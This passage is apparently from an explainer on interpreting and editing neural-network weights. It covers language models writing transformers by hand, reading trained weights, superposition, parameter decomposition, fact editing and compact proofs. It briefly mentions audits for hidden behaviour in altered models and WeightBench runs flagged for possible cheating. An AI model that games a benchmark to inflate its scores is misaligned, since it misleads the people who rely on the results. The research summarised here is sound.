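Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, found a similar difference across more tasks. They asked Claude models to write transformers by hand and revise them after seeing how the transformers scored. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, the transformers written by Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on new examples every time.

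One task was to find the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. The network repeatedly replaces the numbers A and B with their difference and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, and finally 4 and 0, so the answer is 4. Three ReLU units are enough for each step:

```
difference = ReLU(A - B) + ReLU(B - A)
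smaller    = ReLU(A) - ReLU(A - B)
```

The network contains this block once and runs it 1,000 times. The repetition is part of the architecture, and the weights determine what the block does each time.

Mehta and colleagues took the idea for these tasks from AdderBoard, a public competition to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that AdderBoard accepts both trained and hand-coded networks, so an adder can be built either by training its weights or by writing them. An exact algorithm can also fit into very few weights. For the 13 algorithmic tasks, the smallest networks Opus 5.5 wrote that got every practice example right had a median of 166 weights.

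The written networks did less well on language. The best one for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative worked reasonably well. It contains detectors for 1,515 word patterns that the model selected, and it reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". But for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the written networks were worse than always giving the most common answer.

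Mehta and colleagues also tested how well people might understand the written networks. Opus 5.5 described each of its best networks in at most 200 words, and a new session of the model rebuilt the network from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks again reached 100% accuracy, and the language networks lost an average of 1.4 percentage points. A short description therefore contained almost everything that mattered about these weights. The many small adjustments in a trained digit network would be much harder to compress in this way.

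### Written and trained weights on new levels

Lehmann compared the two kinds of weights on 20 games that had never been published. Language models wrote weights for a network with 57,289 of them after reading each game's source code. Other copies of the network trained on some of the game's levels. The table compares networks written by Astra, which could revise them after failures, with networks trained to imitate a program that finds the shortest solution:

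| Weights | Success on levels used for feedback or training | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 80% | 56% |
| Trained on some levels | 95% | 11% |
| Trained on all levels, including the "new" ones | 94% | 90% |

Astra had the source code, which specifies how the game works in every level, whereas the trained networks had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations on them. The second row therefore does not show that training cannot produce general rules. The third row shows that the architecture can hold weights that solve most of the levels, but those weights came from training on the same levels.

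The two kinds of weights differed more clearly when the appearance of the levels changed. Lehmann redrew familiar levels with different colours, shapes and orientations but kept the rules of the game. The success rate fell from 92% to 13% for the networks trained on some levels, but by only about 1 percentage point for Astra's networks. Astra's source code included examples of several visual styles, and its instructions said that others would follow. In the first layers of the written networks, many detectors responded in the same way to different colours. The trained networks had a separate pattern of weights for every colour, so what they had learned depended on the colours in their training examples.

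The written weights were also sensitive to small changes. Lehmann added random noise to 18 written networks. Noise of one ten-millionth of the weights' typical size reduced success from 51% to 31%, partly because weights that had been exactly zero no longer were. Noise a thousand times larger reduced it to 5%. Further training with PPO reduced success to 4% by the first measurement. A random change of the same size did about as much harm, so the damage was not specific to training. But when Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, Astra produced some that tolerated about 10,000 times as much, with only slightly lower success.

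Language models did better when they could also design the architecture. Astra's networks then solved 90% of the new levels. Across the strongest models' networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. When Lehmann replaced Astra's weights with ordinary starting values and trained the same architectures, the resulting networks solved only 1% of the new levels.

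This happened partly because training needs small changes in a weight to have small effects on the error. If a unit works as a switch and is firmly off, a slight change in a weight leaves it off, so the training program gets no indication of which way to move the weight. An architecture that suits a written program can therefore be almost impossible to train.

Lehmann tested the models' explanations of five of the best written networks by removing the parts the models had named. Fourteen of 17 predictions about the effects were correct. In one network, a group of units was supposed to compute which cells a player could reach by spreading outwards from a starting point. Setting those units to zero reduced the success rate from 97% to 0%. Researchers can run this test on trained networks too, but they first have to find the parts, whereas a written network comes with a proposed list.

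### What a reader finds in trained weights

Written networks are easy to translate back into programs. For trained networks, Goworek and colleagues found that two language models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, can name the game a network plays, and both were right in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each array, both models did no better than guessing, so they had been using the weights.

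However, most of the information came from the input layer. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell of the board. If an input is always zero during training, its weights don't affect the output, so they stay close to their small starting values. Large weights therefore show where objects appeared. Goedecke used a few lines of Python to plot the weights as a heatmap, which clearly shows the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man.

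The Turing team trained networks on three new games to see whether Astra could learn more than a game's layout. In Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine holes, and the player has to walk to a mole and then choose "do nothing" to hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it inferred that stepping on a mole was enough to hit it and that the network avoided "do nothing". In another game, it did not discover that a spaceship was firing the objects the player had to dodge. It did better once with a shooting game, where it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire at targets because the player never left the middle row.

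The models recovered a complete program from the written Breakout network, but mostly a map from the trained ones. The conditions differed, because the translators could use Python and knew the rules of Breakout, while Astra had no tools or rules when it read the trained networks. However, the translators could also reproduce the written network's outputs when they knew nothing about the game. Nobody reported a similar translation of a trained network.

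Language models with tools can find some of the structure inside trained networks. In one of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra used a published method based on matrix multiplication to find attention heads that copy earlier text. Neel Nanda, whose team had analysed the modular-addition network, wrote on X that Astra was surprisingly good at "old school" research, "rather than anything spooky". Claude Opus 5.5 also found the most important copying head in all 15 of Kundu's trials, but it said every time that the network had been trained on English, when some had been trained on Python code or Japanese in Roman letters.

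### Correct arithmetic with the wrong meanings

Ahmed designed a test to separate information a language model reads in a network's weights from its prior knowledge. The networks in the test sort images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a famous dataset. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of one network as text, without tools or class names, and correctly identified the dataset.

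Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before, and its weights still separated vehicles from animals. Claude found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 formed a group, but it interpreted them using the standard order, so it mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

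Claude had found a real pattern in the numbers but supplied its meaning from memory. MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* contains words for the organism's stain and shape, whereas a row of output weights doesn't contain the word "truck". A reader might still discover that an output responds to wheels by tracing the computation from the pixels. Claude's answers in Ahmed's tests showed no sign that it had traced the computation this way, and in several replies it said it had only partly examined the middle layers.

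In another case, Claude read a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly noticed that a feature it described as dark green favoured output 4, but concluded that this output meant "frog" when it meant trees. Most of these tests were single runs, and tracing about 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed's results therefore show that a correct answer about a famous dataset is weak evidence of understanding, but not that the weights are unreadable.

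### Training a model to read weights

Ahmed's results raise the question of whether language models fail to read the individual numbers or fail to follow the steps that connect them. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read the weights of tiny transformers and predict their outputs. When the model had to do several steps of the calculation in a single forward pass, its accuracy did not rise above 45%. It had learned a shortcut that did not use the weights of the layer it was supposed to simulate.

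Kabra and colleagues then used the language model only to multiply a network's values by its weights, one array at a time, while ordinary code applied the other functions and passed on the results. Accuracy on transformers outside the language model's training data rose to 99%. The model could therefore use the numbers, but needed ordinary code to combine the steps. The transformers in the study had only about 2,000 weights, and the researchers do not know whether the method would work on models of a realistic size.

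Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, compared how well general-purpose language models handle 42 tasks, on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. The models could use code to analyse the weights, but strict limits applied to running the networks. Scores range from 0 to 1:

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
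| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible repairs | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks. The scores are lower limits, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating counted as zero until someone reviewed them. Even so, both models were much better at writing a small network than at repairing an existing one, and no model came close to matching the repairs that training could make to a language model. A model writing a network from scratch can choose a design that is easy to express in weights, but to repair a trained network it has to find the relevant weights among many others and change them without damaging the network's other abilities. Researchers who have tried to audit models for hidden behaviour by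 reading their weights have been more successful at identifying altered models than at discovering what the alterations do.

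## Taking trained weights apart, editing them and checking them

A technician can find rule 7 of the door alarm, change it without touching any other rule, and check the alarm's behaviour against the rule's wording. Researchers have tried to do the same with trained weights, but even finding the relevant weights is difficult because a single weight often serves several purposes.

### Several features in one number

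Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a small network can represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French.

Suppose a network has to squeeze two features, a and b, into a single number and then recover both. It can use the weights 1 and −1:

```
middle      = a - b
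recovered a = ReLU(middle)
recovered b = ReLU(-middle)
```

| a | b | middle | recovered a | recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but gets both wrong when they occur together. If they rarely occur together, storing a second feature is worth the occasional error.

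Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to squeeze five features into two numbers. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon. With simplified sizes, the five features correspond to these pairs of numbers:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
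|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Any later weight that multiplies the first number affects the response to all five features, so an engineer who changes that weight to adjust the response to feature 1 also changes the responses to the other four. The features also interfere with one another. Feature 1 on its own produces a weak signal of 0.31 for features 2 and 5. The networks learned a small negative bias that removes such weak signals.

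These networks were tiny and trained on artificial data. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a similar problem in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The researchers multiplied its arrays of weights to calculate how strongly each token or feature directly influences the other features and the outputs. This turned the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections, which all have to share the same 256 numbers at each position.

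The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to the output "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other connections outweigh it. For example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. None of the three main paths through the network ranks "E" first, but all three give it a fairly high score, and it has the highest total.

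Someone who read the largest weights as rules would therefore list "after IN, predict utions", a rule that never helps the model. Sorting connections by their measured effect works better than sorting them by size. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. Even so, the helpful connections outnumbered the model's weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this kind of interference a central obstacle to moving from explaining single predictions to describing a whole model.

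### Splitting weights into simple parts

If each weight serves several purposes, researchers can try to split the weights into parts that each serve one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method from the AI company Goodfire. Unlike training a weight-sparse transformer, this method works on an ordinary model that has already been trained.

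The method treats each array of weights as a sum of "rank-one" arrays. A rank-one array takes one weighted sum of its inputs and sends the result out in one fixed pattern. Here is a small example, in which the columns stand for two inputs, a and b, and the rows for two outputs:

```
part A        part B        sum

1   1         1  -1         2   0
0   0         1  -1         1  -1
```

Part A calculates a + b and sends it to the first output. Part B calculates a − b and sends it to both outputs. The model file would hold only the sum of the two parts' weights. In that sum, the weight from b to the first output is 0 because 1 and −1 cancel, so neither part can be identified from it. Removing part B makes no difference when a and b are equal, because it calculates zero, and the same is true of part A when b is −a.

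The same array can be split in endless other ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts with four properties:

- Together, the parts add up to the original weights.
- For any one input, the model needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the parts it does not need leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third property is the most demanding, and training for it uses a method called adversarial ablation. A second network predicts which parts the model needs for a given input. A search procedure then looks for the most damaging way to weaken or remove the other parts, and training adjusts the parts to withstand it.

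A milder test, which removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once, would miss parts that cancel each other out. If two parts push an answer equally hard in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one does. A useless decomposition would also pass the milder test if it had a separate part for every training text, each built to reproduce the output for that text alone. Such a list of memorised answers would not explain how the network works, much like the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. Adversarial ablation detects it because leaving some of the other texts' parts switched on spoils the output.

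Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When the model ran with only the parts predicted to matter, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the parts leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

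The parts also failed the strictest version of the test. They held up fairly well against a 20-step search for removals that would change the model's output, but after 160 steps the search found removals that changed it completely. The researchers want better results but not perfect ones, because a thorough enough search can always exploit faint noise in parts that hardly matter.

### How the model closes a bracket

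In one of the team's examples, the model gives ">" a probability of 55% after the text "< u , v". The researchers found 158 parts that contribute to this prediction. When they removed the two with the strongest direct influence, the probability fell to 5% and the model shifted towards other marks such as ")". It still detected that a bracket was open, but no longer which kind.

Attention carries the information about the opening bracket to the last position. In the first layer involved, attention draws mostly on recent tokens, whatever they are. Its output helps attention in the next layer focus more specifically on an opening mark. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention output at the last position, the probability of ">" fell to 2%, while that of ")" rose from 8% to 28%.

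Without adversarial ablation, they then found a smaller circuit with 14 parts. It predicted ">" correctly, but it failed completely when the search procedure could switch the other parts partly on. In a similar example, the model had to continue "The princess lost" with "her". A circuit of six parts gave "her" a probability of 90%, compared with 59% for the full model. The circuit found with adversarial ablation had 150 parts. The six parts promote the right word but do not suppress the parts that promote other words.

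Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small for this reason. This supports Drori's criticism of pruning. It also means that "if an angle bracket is open, close it" fairly summarizes what the model does with this text, but that the weights behind this behavior do much more than a two-line rule.

### Comparison with other methods and larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire compared the weight parts they found with transcoders, the type of substitute layer that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When each method was trained in its usual way, Goodfire's method needed fewer active parts to reproduce the model equally well. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same goal, although the transcoders then did worse on goals they had not been trained for.

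When the researchers allowed more parts, transcoders used nearly all the extra ones, often by dividing one general feature into several narrow ones. Goodfire's method kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, even with eight times as many available. This is some evidence that the number of parts it finds reflects the network rather than the researchers' choice.

Taking a whole model apart requires a lot of computing power. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the amount required by recovering only the parts needed for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. From the same 67-million-weight model, they extracted 1,638 parts that handle CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition. A model made only of these parts predicted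 CSS much as the original did, but in English text it tended to repeat "the".

The choice of inputs affects what the method finds. It found 77 parts for two three-word prompts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 for the same prompts. The count is lower partly because parts that always work together on those prompts can merge into one. The method may also miss a backup mechanism if another mechanism is enough to produce the output.

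In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extended parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, but took apart only one of its arrays. To test whether each part responds to a recognisable kind of text, they gave a language model five examples and asked which one did not belong. The language model was right 57% of the time for their parts and 22% for parts found with Goodfire's method, compared with 20% for random guessing.

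They match each part to a feature in the network's internal values, and train the parts to reproduce the array's own output instead of the model's final answer. They left out Goodfire's requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or negative effects. Their parts are therefore easier to recognise in a large model but have not passed the test that exposed the 14-part bracket circuit. The largest model they took apart completely was GPT-2 small, from 2019.

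### Changing one part by hand

Once researchers have found a part, they can try to change it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept the weighted sum that detects the emoticon (the condition, in terms of rule 7) and replaced the pattern that the part sends out (the action) with one that strongly favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

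The edit also changed predictions for other tokens. The researchers compared these side effects with those of fine-tuning, in which a training program learned a small addition to the same array of weights. Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed predictions less than the hand edit near emoticons, but more in other text. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also acknowledges this gap. The team tried only one way of editing the part, but it also picked a favourable case, because a few of the model's parts deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

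Vigouroux and Sharkey made a cleaner edit in a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually load two common libraries with the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the researchers found parts of the model specific to each line. Removing these parts erased both completions with very little effect on other text. When the researchers swapped the outgoing patterns of two pairs of parts, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

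The swap is good evidence that the parts do what the researchers thought, because the search for those parts did nothing to make the swap work. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it on only those two pairs. They also point out that short, fixed phrases are easy to edit, and that facts about the world will probably be harder.

### Editing single facts

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from 2022, changes a fact the model has learned by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of one layer. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which changes many facts at once, treat the ReLU-type layers as lookup tables. A person supplies the new fact, and the method calculates a change to the weights that makes the model output it.

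If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, and RippleEdits, a test published in 2024 by Cohen and other researchers, checks for them. The editing methods of the time often changed the stated fact but not the facts that should have changed with it.

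A file of rules can avoid this problem by storing the tower's city once and using a general rule to derive the country. If the file stores the country separately, an editor has to correct both entries, but can search the file for every entry about the tower. A trained network, by contrast, may have learned the city, the country and the travel advice from different texts, through different weights.

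Ripple effects were still being researched in 2026. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict them by measuring how entangled a model's internal representations are, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to handle a fact together with its neighbours. Sometimes the edit itself fails. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on 100 edits from RippleEdits, most of them about multi-token names. A version of MEMIT often failed the preliminary check that the model had accepted the new fact.

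Repeated editing causes further damage. According to *KLOD* (2026), models can lose earlier edits as more are made, and get worse at reasoning and answering questions. The paper suggests that each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of answers it was not supposed to affect, and that these shifts add up. Some newer methods try to prevent this by allowing only changes that preserve a chosen set of other knowledge. Astra's edit to Qwen avoided part of the problem because it changed a general habit and did not have to keep related facts consistent.

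### Proving what a network does

A technician who has edited rule 7 can check the change by reading the new wording. Researchers usually check a trained network by testing a sample of inputs, but as Kripke's quus example shows, this doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on other inputs. Mathematical proofs can give guarantees, though most only show that small changes to a particular input would not change the network's answer.

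Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted guarantees that cover all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run every one, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

Gross and colleagues then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number gets most of the weight, and the network copies it. A proof can use this structure to cover many inputs at once. For the input 5, 40, 12, 9, for example, they proved that if the network is right about every list made only of 40, a final 9 and copies of either 5 or 12, it must also be right about the original list. They therefore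 had to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

The table compares this proof with running every input and with a still shorter proof. The costs are estimates, and the last column gives the accuracy that each method guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
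| Also use approximations of the network's parts | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy. A proof must use the worst case for anything it does not explain. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each move a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice these shifts may nearly cancel out, but unless someone can show why, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.8, the proof fails even though the network never makes a mistake. Some of the team's shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero for this reason.

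Better explanations gave higher guarantees. The approximations treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and the guarantees were higher for networks where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation of a network, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof and a high guarantee.

Running every input also takes about 80 times as much work for lists of five numbers as for lists of four, while the proof with three different numbers takes only about 1.6 times as much. For a language model, running every input is infeasible. Goodfire's small model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and reads up to 512 at a time, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 2,400 digits. An explanation could make a proof possible in principle, but Gross and colleagues worked with networks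 that had a single attention layer and no ReLU layers. They expect small unexplained errors to be a serious difficulty in deeper networks, where the errors can build up from layer to layer.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is one, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a helpful reply or a handwritten 9.

### Unforeseen effects in files of rules

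Checking a single rule is easier than checking a whole file of them. Suppose someone adds a fire precaution to the door alarm:

```
RULE 12
IF    smoke = yes
THEN  open all doors
```

Both rules work as intended. But in a fire, rule 12 opens the doors, visitors without badges hurry out, and rule 7 sounds the intruder alarm. Neither rule refers to the other, and a person could check each against its wording without noticing the problem.

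This can happen in many more ways in larger files. MYCIN's almost 500 rules form nearly 125,000 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more rules. Running every case soon becomes impossible with rules too, since 40 yes-or-no facts have more than a trillion combinations. The chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early also came from code that people wrote. Predicting how a large system will behave is therefore difficult whether people wrote its rules or training set its weights.

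Rules still give an engineer a much better place to start. A search for "door" finds rules 7 and 12, and the engineer can read and correct both. To get a comparable list for a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues had to train a second network and run a long search, and some of the parts they found have no simple description. One part that helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost" responds to women's names but also responds in scientific texts.
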